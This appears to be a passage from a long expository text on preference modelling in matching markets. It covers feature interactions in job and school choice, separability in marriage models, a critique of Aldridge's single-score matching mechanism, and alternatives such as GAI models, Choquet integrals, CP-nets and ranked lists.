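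Workers also trade higher wages for shorter commutes. In a 2021 study, Thomas Le Barbanchon, Roland Rathelot and Alexandra Roulet used French records of the lowest wage and longest commute that unemployed people said they would accept, and of the jobs they took. They estimated that women value a shorter commute about 20% more than men do. This difference could account for about 14% of the gender pay gap that remained after they controlled for characteristics such as the previous job.

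### Three meanings of interaction

Most of these studies report interactions, but the word covers several different things.

| What interacts | Example | Which assumption excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| A person's trait and an object's feature | Women value a short commute more than men do | Everyone has the same weights |
| Two features of one object | A raise is worth more when the commute is short | Each person's values are additive |
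| Unobserved traits of two partners | Two people share a sense of humour that no survey records | "Separability" in models of the marriage market |

Interactions between people and features are common in this research and are compatible with additivity. A woman and a man may put different weights on a commute, for example, while each still adds its value to the value of pay. In *Salary, flexibility or career opportunity?* (2023), 1,796 people chose between hypothetical jobs. Men and women differed in how much they valued advancement, workload and a collegial atmosphere, though a collegial atmosphere was the most important feature for both.

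Even these interactions need careful testing. In the German part of *Preferences for work arrangements* (2021), men clearly preferred jobs with very high pay to jobs with slightly above-average pay, and women showed no clear preference between them. But the difference between men and women was not statistically significant when tested directly, so these results don't establish that men care more about very high pay.

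There is much less evidence on interactions between two features. The New York and medical studies model differences between people in detail, but their main formulas have no term combining two school features or two program features. The closest result is from a 2015 study by Peter Arcidiacono and colleagues, which Wiswall and Zafar cite. It found complementarities between college majors and occupations in male undergraduates' preferences, so the appeal of an occupation depended partly on the major that went with it. None of these studies measures the complementarity between pay and commuting, or between a school's results and its distance from home.

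An experiment could measure the interaction between pay and commute by having people rate jobs with all four combinations of high or low pay and long or short commute, then comparing the effect of higher pay at each commute length. If equal numbers of people rate each of the four jobs, the estimated interaction has twice the standard error of the average effect of pay, so measuring it equally precisely takes four times as many people.

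The result also has to be about values, not just the percentage of people who choose a job. In the common logit version of the random-utility model, raising a job's value by one unit might increase the share of people who choose it from 50% to 73%. If the job was already ahead by two units, the same improvement would raise its share only from 88% to 95%. The improvement would seem to matter less in the better job, even though the values are additive.

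### Separability in models of marriage

The last kind of interaction in the table belongs to models in which partners can divide the value of their match between them, as in Becker's model of marriage. Eugene Choo and Aloysius Siow introduced the standard way of estimating such models in 2006, and Alfred Galichon and Bernard Salanié later generalised it. If man i has education x and woman j has education y, their joint surplus is

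Φ(x, y) + εᵢ(y) + ηⱼ(x).

The first term can be any table of numbers, so the model allows any complementarity between the partners' education levels. The second term is this man's particular liking for women with education y, and the third is this woman's liking for men with education x. *Separability* means there is no further term for how well these two individuals suit each other. So if 1,000 couples form in which both partners went to college, shuffling the partners among those couples would not change anyone's utility.

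In Choo and Siow's version, the analyst can calculate the surplus from the numbers of couples and single people:

Φ(x, y) = log[(couples of types x and y)² / (single men of type x × single women of type y)].

If there are 100 couples in which both partners are college graduates, and 50 male and 50 female graduates stay single, the surplus is log(10,000/2,500), or about 1.4. The complementarity in education is the sum of the surpluses for the two kinds of equally educated couple minus the sum for the two kinds of mixed couple. The numbers of single people cancel out in this subtraction, so the complementarity depends only on the numbers of the four kinds of couple.

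Real couples presumably suit each other in ways that no data set records. Chiappori, Nguyen and Salanié (2026), in *The Econometrics of Matching with Transferable Utility*, simulated what happens when an analyst ignores this. Each simulated market had 500 men and 500 women with two levels of education, and the surplus of every possible couple included a random term for that pair. The researchers raised this term's share of the unexplained variation in surplus in steps, from none to all. For each scenario, they generated 1,000 data sets and estimated Choo and Siow's model on them without the pair term.

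The estimated surpluses were too high, and the error grew with the pair term. This happens because more variety among possible partners makes it easier to find a good one, so more people marry, and the model attributes the extra marriages to education. But the estimated complementarity had very little bias, even when the pair term made up 60% of the unexplained variation. Extra variety increases the numbers of all four kinds of couple in similar proportions, so it mostly cancels out of the comparison. Estimates of how partners divide the surplus were also fairly accurate in the markets with equal numbers at each education level.

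This is reassuring for research on who marries whom, but less so for estimates of how much people gain from marriage. Chiappori and colleagues add that separability matters more when the two sides of the market are very unbalanced, for instance when many more women than men have degrees. Their method also needs large samples. When the data contain only married couples, estimating the complementarity with a standard error of 0.1 requires at least 6,400 marriages, and more if some kinds of couple are rare.

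The result may not hold for additive models of schools and jobs, because the missing term in the simulations was random and unrelated to education. A missing complementarity between pay and commuting depends on both, so leaving it out can distort their weights. Chiappori and colleagues describe a similar problem in their setting, where omitting traits that are correlated with the observed ones can bias the estimates.

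### Forecasts from the wrong formula

Leaving out differences between people can change a welfare estimate considerably. In New York, the gap between neighbourhood assignment and the best possible assignment was 19.0 miles per student in the main model. It fell to 16.0 miles when the economists removed the random differences in weights, and to 15.3 when they removed all interactions between students and schools. Students gain less from choosing schools when they all want the same things. The main conclusion held up better. Deferred acceptance still closed more than three-quarters of the gap in the alternative versions the economists tried.

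A simplified model can also recommend the wrong policy. In *Multidimensional Sorting Under Random Search*, Lindenlaub and Postel-Vinay (2016) simulated a labour market in which workers had two skills and jobs required both to different degrees. They then fitted a model with one index of worker ability and one of job quality. This model overestimated how badly workers and jobs were matched. The assignment it identified as ideal was far from the true ideal, and adopting it could cause sizeable losses. Output in the simulations was still additive across job features for any given worker, so the errors came from ignoring that different workers suit different jobs.

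The worker who values the four salary and commute jobs at 0, 2, 3 and 10 illustrates the effect of leaving out a feature complementarity. Suppose an analyst knows these values and fits an additive formula to them by least squares, with equal weight on each job. In this formula, a raise is worth 4.5, the average of its true value with a long commute (2) and with a short one (7). A shorter commute is worth 5.5, the average of its true value at the low salary (3) and at the high one (8).

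Suppose a proposed rail line would shorten the commute for many workers with these preferences. The formula predicts a gain of 5.5 for each of them. If the line serves equal numbers of well-paid and badly paid workers, the predicted total is correct because the errors cancel. If it serves only badly paid workers, they gain 3 each, and the forecast is almost twice the true gain. If it serves only well-paid workers, they gain 8 each, and the forecast is too low. An additive model can therefore predict the average effect of a policy correctly while misjudging who benefits.

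The estimated value of a feature also depends on which jobs are in the data. A study would estimate the raise's value at 2 if its workers had long commutes and at 7 if they had short ones. Both estimates would be correct for their samples. After the rail line opens, more people have short commutes and a raise becomes more valuable on average, so earlier estimates would be out of date even though nobody's preferences had changed.

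Forecasts are riskier still when they go beyond the range of the data. The residents in Agarwal's study earned between $31,000 and $65,000, but the lawsuit was about whether they should earn nearly as much as physician assistants. The model assumes that a resident would give up the same number of dollars for a better program at any salary. If losing $1,000 matters less to people when they earn more, better-paid residents would give up more than the model predicts. The implicit tuition would then be larger than $23,000, which would strengthen Agarwal's argument that the match did not cause low pay.

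## Matching people by reported feature weights

A clearinghouse could ask people for their feature weights instead of inferring them from choices, as the studies in the previous section did. *Subquadratic Algorithms for Succinct Stable Matching* (Künnemann, Moeller and colleagues, 2015) studies markets of this kind, such as a dating site with too many members for anyone to rank. Members say how much they care about income, height or a sense of humour. The site adds up the weighted features to work out each member's ranking of the others, then looks for a stable matching. If there are few features and each has few possible values, a computer can do this much faster than with arbitrary rankings. People have fewer ways to misrepresent their preferences with weights than with rankings, but Künnemann and colleagues prove that Roth's result still holds with two or more features, so no stable procedure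 is strategy-proof for both sides.

Aldridge's proposal also uses reported weights, but reduces all the features to one score, so matching only requires sorting two lists. Aldridge published the first version in May 2026 and corrected several of its claims that September in *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026). In both versions, each person receives one object and the objects have no preferences.

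### From several features to one score

An example from the September paper has three people, three products and two features.

| | Performance | Design | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 7.65 | 1.82 | 7.76 |
| Product 2 | 5.45 | 3.62 | 6.42 |
| Product 3 | 3.42 | 1.93 | 3.90 |
| Person 1's weights | 8 | 3 | 0.999 |
| Person 2's weights | 6 | 7 | 0.893 |
| Person 3's weights | 5 | 4 | 0.961 |

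1. Put the products' features in a matrix, with one row per product and one column per feature.
2. Find the scoring weights that make the sum of the products' squared scores as large as possible, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. A standard calculation called *singular value decomposition* does this. Here the weights are about 0.92 for performance and 0.38 for design.
3. Score each product with these weights. This step is the *projection*.
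4. Rescale each person's reported weights so that their squares also add up to 1, then score the person with the same 0.92 and 0.38.
5. Sort the people and the products by score, and pair them off from the top.

Person 1 gets product 1, person 3 gets product 2 and person 2 gets product 3.

The method approximates a person's value for a product as the person's score times the product's score. Pairing high scores with high scores then gives the largest total. If the scores on both sides are 2 and 1, this pairing gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, and the opposite pairing gives 4. The approximation is exact if every product has its features in the same proportions. Otherwise it loses some information, and the *second singular value*, σ₂, measures how much the products differ in the most important direction that the score ignores.

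After rescaling, only the ratio of a person's weights counts, so reporting 2 and 2 is the same as reporting 5 and 5. The May version didn't rescale weights, so people could move up the list by doubling all of theirs. But rescaling also discards real differences in how much people care. In the example, the assignment above has a total value of 142.4 by the original weights. Without rescaling, persons 2 and 3 would swap products and the total would be 149.5, the highest possible.

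Aldridge is not quite right to describe the score as the direction in which the objects vary most, because the calculation doesn't subtract each feature's average first. A feature that is high for every product therefore gets a large weight, even though it hardly helps anyone choose. In a May example, three products score 8.5, 1.5 and 5.5 for performance, and 8, 7.5 and 9 for brand. The method puts its largest weight on brand, and Aldridge concludes that brand mainly sets the products apart, although it varies least. The weights in this example are almost exactly proportional to the features of the average product.

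### Fewer questions and less computing

The main advantage of asking for feature weights is that people answer fewer questions. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) extends the argument to AI agents that shop for people. An agent with a short brief from its user can easily produce a few weights, but would struggle to rank hundreds of products.

Sorting is also fast. In a simulated market with 100 people and 20 products, the May version took 15 milliseconds. A general-purpose solver took 18 seconds to maximise *Nash social welfare*, which is the product of everyone's gains over a random assignment, or zero if anyone loses.

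Speed is a weaker argument if the aim is to maximize total value. A computer can multiply each person's weights by each object's features, add the results, and find the best assignment with the Hungarian algorithm, which Aldridge uses as a benchmark in the September paper. A clearinghouse can therefore ask for feature weights without reducing them to one score.

It is less clear whether people know their own weights. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) had people make 14 choices among hypothetical high schools with seven features, such as graduation rates, and then state how much each feature had influenced them. In a sample of 202 parents of teenagers, the stated weights had an average correlation of 0.54 with the weights that best explained their choices. For simulated parents with perfect self-knowledge, the correlation was 0.77. Across four studies, the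 stated weights implied a different choice in 16% to 21% of decisions. Importance ratings from 1 to 9, similar to the ratings out of 10 that Aldridge suggests, were no more accurate.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found better self-knowledge. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films with nine features. The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was at least 0.80 in two studies of homes and was 0.57 for films. These figures aren't directly comparable with the school results because Morris and colleagues compared the nine weights within each person, while Cash and Oppenheimer compared different people's weights on the same feature. A mechanism that identifies who cares most about a short commute also needs accurate comparisons between people.

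Only about 40% of the participants in the home and film studies seemed to weigh all the features and add the results. The others used shortcuts, such as looking at a single feature. Both research teams estimated one weight per feature, so their results can't show whether people could describe a preference for a combination of two features.

### Claims that Aldridge revised

In May, Aldridge wrote that the mechanism had "distributional truthfulness". This property concerns the statistical distance between the list of a person's true weights and the list they report. It treats misreports as random errors, and the proof never uses the rule that assigns the objects, so the same result would hold for any mechanism. The distance also ignores which weight belongs to which feature, so a parent who values maths at 8 and arts at 5 but reports the reverse has a distance of zero.

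In September, Aldridge renamed the property "noise stability" and showed that lying can pay. Suppose two jobs have these scores for pay and commute, where a higher commute score means a shorter trip:

| | Pay | Commute | Projected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 8 | 0.7 | 7.70 |
| Job 2 | 4 | 5 | 5.56 |

One worker has weights of 0.69 and 0.72, and values job 1 at 6.04 and job 2 at 6.38. The other has weights of 0.53 and 0.85. If both are honest, the first worker scores higher and gets job 1. By reporting 0.50 and 0.87 instead, the first worker scores below the second and gets job 2. The first worker gains 0.34 by lying, while the second loses about 1.5 because they also prefer job 2.

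The welfare guarantee changed as well. In May, Aldridge claimed that the mechanism would come close to the highest possible Nash social welfare whenever one direction dominated the features, and reported 99.4% of the optimum in a simulation. But 3 of the 100 people in that simulation did worse than under random assignment, so Nash social welfare was zero by the paper's own definition. The 99.4% is the ratio of the two average utilities, 285.4 and 287.1. In other simulations in the same paper, between 47% and 53% of people did worse than under random assignment, which is about what random assignment would produce.

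The September guarantee holds only under certain conditions. In the simplified model with one score, people with positive scores gain only from objects with above-average scores, and people with negative scores gain only from below-average ones. Everyone can therefore gain only if the number of people with positive scores equals the number of places at above-average objects, a condition called the *feasibility check*. The example with three products fails this check because all three people have positive scores but only two products are above average. No assignment could have helped all three, because they rank the products in the same order and someone has to take the worst one.

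This is awkward for the original claim. The more one direction dominates, the more accurate the score becomes, but the more likely people are to want the same objects. Beyond the feasibility check, the guarantee requires everyone's gain to be large compared with the projection error. The bound on that error is

Δ = √(X − 1) · σ₂,

where X is the number of features.

Aldridge also treats a failed feasibility check as proof that no assignment can make everyone better off than a random one. This is true in the simplified model but not for people's actual values. Suppose one worker cares only about pay and another only about the commute. Both workers have positive scores, but only one of the two jobs above is above average, so the check fails. The mechanism still gives each worker their favourite job.

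### Tests with simulated shoppers

The September paper tests the mechanism on ten invented shoppers, each represented by an AI agent, who compete for ten different pairs of headphones. The headphones have six features, including price and battery life. When all ten shoppers had fairly conventional tastes, they all had positive scores and only six products were above average, so the check failed. Aldridge then replaced four of them with shoppers who disliked features that most people want. The check passed and the total value reached 99.1% of the maximum, but one shopper, a student on a budget, did worse than under random assignment. Aldridge searched 200,000 possible false reports and found one that would have turned the student's loss of 9.6 into a gain of 24.1.

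An exhaustive search of all 3.6 million possible assignments took 16.5 seconds and found one in which every shopper gained. The mechanism achieved only 0.27% of the best result on a version of Nash social welfare that counts losses as tiny gains. The second condition had already failed, because the smallest projected gain was 0.26 and the guarantee required 140.8. Aldridge therefore recommends checking both conditions in every round, and searching for the best assignment directly when they fail and the market is small.

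The September paper also gives an unconditional guarantee for total value, but it allows a shortfall of 2Δ per person, or 704 for the ten shoppers. Once the weights are rescaled as the theorem requires, the total value of any assignment of these headphones lies between about −152 and 152, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any assignment. The mechanism still did well on total value in this case.

Aldridge then simulated 100 markets of the same size. The feasibility check passed in 22. The table compares the mechanism with *serial dictatorship*, in which people take turns in a random order, each picking their favourite remaining object.

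| | People worse off than under random assignment, on average | Modified Nash social welfare (log) |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 50.3% | 6.5 |
| Aldridge's mechanism | 15.6% | 17.4 |
| Serial dictatorship | 14.8% | 18.0 |
| Highest total value | 12.8% | 20.0 |

The mechanism did far better than random assignment and about as well as serial dictatorship. That is a modest result, because serial dictatorship is strategy-proof and doesn't require anyone to report feature weights. Serial dictatorship also works when features are complementary, since people choose between whole objects. These simulations couldn't show that advantage, because all the shoppers had additive preferences.

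### Two workers and two jobs

Aldridge acknowledges in the May paper that the mechanism assumes additive preferences, which exclude any extra value from having, for example, a high salary with a short commute. The paper recommends other mechanisms when such combinations matter. In Aldridge's simulations, when pairs of features had extra value together, the mechanism's average result was 5.3% better than random assignment, compared with 1.8% for additive preferences. When a small neural network determined people's values, the result was 1.3% worse than random. The 5.3% gain doesn't show that complementarities are harmless, because they can also make the best assignment more valuable, and the published comparison is only with random assignment.

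Matching people by reported feature weights can go wrong. Suppose job A has high pay and a long commute, and job C has high pay and a short commute. In thousands of dollars a year, worker 1 values high pay alone at 2, a short commute alone at 2, and both together at 10. Worker 2 values high pay at 5, a short commute at 3, and both together at 8, the sum of the two.

| | Job A | Job C | Extra value of C |
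|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1, true values | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Worker 1, from weights reported one feature at a time | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Worker 1, from weights fitted to all four combinations | 3.5 | 8.5 | 5 |
| Worker 2 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

A clearinghouse gets the highest total, 10 + 5 = 15, by giving C to worker 1, who gains more than worker 2 from having C instead of A. If the clearinghouse asks about one feature at a time, worker 1 truthfully reports 2 and 2. Under the formula, C is then worth only 4 to worker 1, so the clearinghouse gives it to worker 2. The total is 10, as the clearinghouse expected, but giving C to worker 1 would have produced 15.

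Least squares gives a better answer here. Fitting an additive formula to worker 1's values for all four combinations of pay and commute (0, 2, 2 and 10), as in the rail-line example, gives each feature a weight of 5, the average of 2 and 8. *Symmetric approximations of pseudo-Boolean functions with applications to influence indexes* (2010) explains that Hammer and Holzman proved this in general: the weight of each yes-or-no feature is always the average of what it adds across all combinations of the others. With these weights, the clearinghouse correctly gives C to worker 1.

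Fitted weights can also make the match worse. Suppose there are only two jobs, both badly paid, one nearby and one far away. The short commute is worth 2 to worker 1 and 3 to worker 2, so worker 2 should get the nearby job. But worker 1's fitted weight is 5, so a match based on fitted weights would give the job to worker 1. Using the weights reported one at a time would correctly give it to worker 2. To fit the weights for C, the clearinghouse would also have to ask about whole jobs, which loses some of the advantage of asking about features.

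Both workers rank C above A under every set of weights in the table, so the mistake is only in how much they prefer it. A serial dictatorship would give C to whoever chose first, and in a random order the expected total would be 12.5. If the workers could bid, worker 1 would win C by paying between 3 and 8 more than the price of A. Such prices exist because each worker takes only one job, which guarantees the substitutes condition explained in a later section.

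### The separate loss from using one score

The mistake above comes from the additive formula, even when the clearinghouse uses every weight. Aldridge's projection can cause a further loss. Suppose each job gets a 1 for each good feature and a 0 otherwise, so A is (1, 0) and C is (1, 1). The decomposition puts a weight of 0.85 on pay and 0.53 on the commute. C therefore scores higher than A, and the worker with the higher score gets C.

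| How the clearinghouse decides | Worker 1 reports 2 and 2 | Worker 1 reports 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total from the reported weights | C to worker 2 | C to worker 1 |
| Sorting by score, May version | C to worker 2 | C to worker 1 |
| Sorting by score, September version | C to worker 2 | C to worker 2 |

In the September version, worker 1 scores 0.97 with either report and worker 2 scores 1.00. Better weights make no difference, because the mechanism uses only their ratio.

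To see the effect of projection alone, suppose worker 1's preferences are additive, with each feature worth 5, so there is no complementarity. C is worth 10 to worker 1 and A is worth 5, so the best total is still 15. The September mechanism nevertheless gives C to worker 2, for a total of 13. The two jobs differ only in their commute, which worker 1 cares about more, but the score depends mostly on pay, which is the same in both. Rescaling doesn't cause this error, because the short commute is worth 0.71 to worker 1 and 0.51 to worker 2 after rescaling, and comparing those values directly would still give C to worker 1.

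Aldridge suggests reducing the projection error by using several scores instead of one. This would not help with complementarities, because the formula would still be additive. An interaction term for high pay with a short commute could capture worker 1's preferences, but Aldridge points out that such terms add dimensions, which makes it harder for a single score to represent the objects accurately.

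## Ways to let features interact, and their price

In the two-worker example, the clearinghouse gave the well-paid nearby job to the wrong person because its formula had no place for the extra value of high pay with a short commute. The simplest repair is an *interaction term*, an extra term in a value formula that depends on two or more features jointly. With one term for every pair of features, the linear feature model becomes

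U(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + w₁₂x₁x₂ + w₁₃x₁x₃ + … .

Worker 1 values high pay at 2, a short commute at 2 and both together at 10, so the term for this pair is 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. It counts only for jobs with both features, because the product is zero otherwise. The formula now matches worker 1's true values, so a clearinghouse that maximizes total value gives worker 1 the well-paid nearby job, job C. This raises the total from 10 to 15.

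To measure an interaction without explaining the term to workers, the clearinghouse can ask what high pay and a short commute are worth together, then subtract their separate values. This takes many questions, because n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten features and 190 for twenty. Multiplying the features also assumes that each extra thousand in pay raises the value of a saved minute by the same amount. Using a separate number for every combination of levels avoids this assumption, but with ten levels per feature, the 45 pairs among ten features need 3,645 numbers on top of the additive formula's 100.

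Interactions between pairs of features are not always enough. Suppose some jobs are remote, and worker 1 values a remote job, wherever the employer is, exactly as much as an office job with a short commute.

| | Low pay | High pay |
|---|---|---|
| Office job, long commute | 0 | 2 |
| Office job, short commute | 2 | 10 |
| Remote job, distant employer | 2 | 10 |
| Remote job, nearby employer | 2 | 10 |

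A formula with terms for single features and pairs can match the first seven of these values, but it then gives the well-paid remote job with a nearby employer a value of 16 instead of 10. Correcting this requires a term of −6 for all three features together, and ten features form 120 such triples. Recording the worker's actual travel time, as in the earlier example of remote jobs, is much simpler because the formula then needs only one interaction term.

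Interaction terms help less when a mechanism reduces everything to one score, as Aldridge's does. Suppose the two-worker market treats "high pay with a short commute" as a third feature, and worker 1 correctly reports weights of 2, 2 and 6. The September version scores worker 1 at 0.82 and worker 2 at 0.86, so worker 2 still gets job C. The bound on the projection error also rises from 0.62 to 1.08.

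### Adding up groups of features

An analyst who knows which features interact can avoid most of these numbers. *Generalized additive independence* (GAI), which Fishburn introduced in 1967, adds up the values of groups of features, and a feature can belong to more than one group. For salary, commute and remote work, one such formula is

U = u₁(salary, commute) + u₂(commute, remote).

Here the commute can interact with both pay and remote work, but at any given distance, a raise has to be worth the same in an office job as in a remote one. This isn't true for worker 1, who values a raise at 2 in a distant office job and at 8 in a remote job with an equally distant employer. All three features therefore belong in one group, which takes seven numbers if the worst job is worth zero. Seven other yes-or-no features that don't interact would add one number each, for a total of 14, including the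 three-way term. The formula with every pair needs 55 numbers and leaves that term out.

A GAI formula requires a weaker version of the lottery test for additive utility. A person must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever both offer the same chances of each combination of features within each group. In *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility*, Bacchus and Grove (2013; first published 1995) give the example of someone who values being healthy and wealthy at 5, healthy but poor at 2, wealthy but ill at 1, and neither at 0. This person prefers an even chance of both or neither, worth 2.5, to an equal chance of each of the four outcomes, worth 2, so the two features must be in the same group. They also prove that an analyst can always draw these dependencies as a graph and read the groups from it.

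Group values are harder to ask people for, because they have no meaning on their own. Suppose u₁ is 10 for high pay with a short commute and 5 for high pay with a long one. An analyst could subtract 5 from every value of u₁ with a short commute, add 5 to every value with a long commute, and make the opposite changes in u₂. Every job would keep the same total, but with high pay, u₁ would now be 5 for the short commute and 10 for the long one. A worker asked for the value of high pay with a short commute could therefore truthfully answer 10 or 5.

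Braziunas and Boutilier (2012; first published 2005), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, solve this problem by making the questions more specific:

1. Choose a reference job, such as a badly paid office job with a long commute.
2. To learn about pay and commute, fix every feature that shares a group with either of them. Here the worker would assume an office job.
3. Ask the worker to compare one combination of pay and commute with a lottery between the best and worst combinations. The question can leave out all other features.
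4. Ask about two whole jobs for each group, to put the groups on a common scale.

An earlier method by Christophe Gonzales and Patrice Perny required questions about whole options at every stage. Braziunas and Boutilier tested their own method on rental cars with 26 features, which allow about 62 billion combinations. Their formula had 13 groups of features and 378 numbers. With simulated customers, 50 well-chosen questions removed at least half of the initial error, while 100 random questions removed at most a fifth.

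GAI is much less useful when there are few options. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), by the same researchers, also applies it to a catalogue of 186 apartments with eight features. The formula needed 156 numbers, hardly fewer than one value for each apartment. A city with a hundred schools is closer to this case than to the rental cars. Both papers assume the analyst already knows which features belong together.

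### The Choquet integral

Another approach is to give a weight to every set of features instead of every single feature. The *Choquet integral*, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, combines these weights with a job's scores. Each feature has a score from 0 to 1. The weight μ of the empty set is 0, the weight of all features together is 1, and adding a feature never lowers the weight. If x₍₁₎ is the job's lowest score, x₍₂₎ the next lowest and so on, the value is

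C(x) = x₍₁₎ · μ(all features) + (x₍₂₎ − x₍₁₎) · μ(all but the lowest) + … + (x₍ₙ₎ − x₍ₙ₋₁₎) · μ(the highest alone).

On this scale, worker 1 has a weight of 0.2 for pay, 0.2 for the commute and 1 for both. Suppose a job scores 0.8 for pay and 0.3 for the commute. Both features score at least 0.3, which contributes 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Pay exceeds that level by 0.5, which contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The job is worth 0.4, or 4 on the worker's original scale.

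Ten features have 1,022 sets that need a weight. *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) calls direct use of the full method "hardly feasible" for this reason. Analysts usually prefer the *2-additive* form, which the mathematician Michel Grabisch developed and which allows interactions only between pairs:

C(x) = Σ mᵢxᵢ + Σ mᵢⱼ · min(xᵢ, xⱼ).

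A model with pairwise interactions needs one number for each feature and one for each pair, or 55 numbers for ten features. *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe* (2019) suggests finding these numbers indirectly, so that people don't have to state them.

For worker 1, the numbers are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which are the earlier weights and interaction term divided by ten. With yes-or-no features the two formulas are identical, because the minimum of two zeros or ones equals their product. They differ for jobs in between. In the job above, a further raise adds value at a rate of 2 under the Choquet formula, because the poor commute sets the minimum, and at a rate of 3.8 under the product formula. Which formula is right depends on the worker, and a clearinghouse would have to ask about middling jobs to find out.

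With a negative interaction, the result behaves more like the maximum of two scores than the minimum, as *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) explains. This suits remote work and a short commute, since either one saves the worker a long trip. The full Choquet integral can match all eight of worker 1's values, but the 2-additive form can't because it has no three-way term.

The method also needs a common scale. Taking the minimum of a pay score and a commute score makes sense only if a score of 0.3 is equally good on both, and people may find that hard to judge. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) treats constructing such a scale as a separate problem. An additive formula avoids this problem because its weights can adjust for differences in scale.

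Analysts often summarise a Choquet model with the *Shapley index*, which *An outranking Choquet integral formulation for multi-criteria sorting problems with heterogeneous scales* (2019) describes as the average importance of a feature. For worker 1, the index is 0.5 for both pay and commute. These values equal the earlier least-squares weights of 5 divided by 10, so a clearinghouse that kept only the index would be using an additive formula again.

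### Preferences that depend on another feature

A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, does without numbers. In the method of Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011; first published 2004), in *CP-nets*, people say which features affect their preference about each feature, and then what they prefer in each case, other things equal. For example, a worker who likes working from home could state:

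- High pay is better than low pay.
- A remote job is better than an office job.
- In an office job, a short commute is better than a long one. In a remote job, the distance doesn't matter.

The last preference takes only two short sentences to state here, though no additive formula can express it. However, these statements leave many comparisons open, such as whether the worker would take a badly paid remote job over a well-paid office job nearby. A clearinghouse that needs a complete ranking would have to ask the worker about those comparisons.

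Stated preferences can also imply rankings that people may not expect. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup whatever the wine, and prefers white wine with the fish and red wine with the vegetables. The diner must then rank fish soup with the wrong wine above vegetable soup with the right one. In general, a preference takes priority over those that depend on it.

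Worker 1 needs a more complicated network. This worker cares about remote work only when the commute is long, and about the commute only when the job isn't remote, so each preference depends on the other. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar diner who wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and also meat with red wine and fish with white. Networks with such loops can be contradictory. The paper proves that comparing two options in them is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This hardly matters for three features, since a computer can list all eight kinds of job, but it could matter for dozens.

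The more serious limitation for matching is that CP-nets don't record how strong preferences are. Both workers in the two-worker example prefer high pay and a short commute, so their networks are identical and can't show who should get job C. CP-nets are most useful when a preference disappears or reverses. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) assumes that most decision problems have no reversals. If so, CP-nets miss the more common kind of interaction, where the better level of a feature stays better but its value changes with the other features.

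### Ranking whole objects

People can avoid all these formulas by ranking the jobs themselves, which covers even combinations of features that no analyst has thought of. But they have to know the jobs, and there may be many. The American residency match had 5,487 programs in 2023, according to *Natural interviewing equilibria in matching settings*. An applicant can interview at only a small fraction of them.

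Most applicants submit short lists. *The cost of strategy-proofness in school choice* (2022) reports that 10,131 applicants to secondary schools in Budapest ranked only four schools on average. This doesn't prove that ranking is too hard, because some students may be sure of a place or find few schools acceptable. In Chile, the rules limited applicants to ranking eight of more than 1,000 university programs before 2011 and ten from then on, according to *Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems* (2025).

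A cap on list length makes honest ranking risky even under deferred acceptance, because an application with no chance of success uses up a place on the list. Applicants in Chile seem to respond to this. *Causal Effects in Matching Mechanisms with Strategically Reported Preferences* (2023) cites research by Larroucau and Rios comparing students' lists with their answers to a survey. Students with lower scores more often left medicine off the top of their list, even if they had named it as their first choice in the survey. Applications to medicine dropped sharply at scores between 700 and 750, where most programs have their cutoffs. An analyst who took these lists as honest would wrongly conclude that students with lower scores don't want to be doctors.

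People also misreport when they have nothing to gain. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023) found in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* that 11% of college applicants in Hungary passed up a free chance of a tuition waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these choices changed the outcome, at an average cost of $6,600, so only about 1% to 2% of all applicants lost anything. Mistakes were more common when they were likely to cost less, and Shorrer and Sóvágó (2024) found that applicants made more of them when admission with a waiver became more selective.

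Education and advice don't eliminate the problem. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, studied highly educated applicants. The organisers had told them in numerous ways that honesty was the best strategy, but a large fraction still ranked an unfunded place above a funded one in the same program, and weaker applicants did so more often. American medical students may make similar mistakes. Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020), in *Misunderstanding the Match*, surveyed 140 students at one medical school, and 63% said their view of their own competitiveness would influence their residency list at least moderately. The students were answering about future lists, so the survey doesn't show how many would misreport.

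Some of this behaviour may be an attempt to avoid disappointment rather than a sign of confusion. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) proposes this explanation, since being turned down by a school hurts more if the applicant ranked it first. In the paper's model, an honest list is always best if the applicant is likely enough to get into their favourite school. This fits the evidence that weaker applicants misreport more. It also suggests that replacing lists with feature weights might not make people more honest, because they could still play down a feature they expect to miss out on.

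Even an honest list doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one option to another. A clearinghouse can use list positions as a rough substitute and minimise the average rank people get. In the Budapest data, this would place the average student 16% of the way down their list, compared with 35% under deferred acceptance. But this method treats the step from first to second choice as equally important for everyone, and it gives people a reason to lie. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, a few participants deliberately moved a popular school up to second or third place, which made the procedure more likely to give them their real first choice.

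### Which questions to ask

The argument for asking about features is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Braziunas and Boutilier cite a 1978 review of consumer research for the claim that people can meaningfully compare options with no more than five or six features. In their simulations of the rental-car problem, they measured the most that a customer could lose by following the computer's recommendation. Asking only about small groups of features reduced this maximum loss from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 steps, provided that some of the questions involved lotteries. Only methods that also asked about whole cars reduced it to zero. But the simulated customers never made mistakes, and real people might find the lottery questions difficult.

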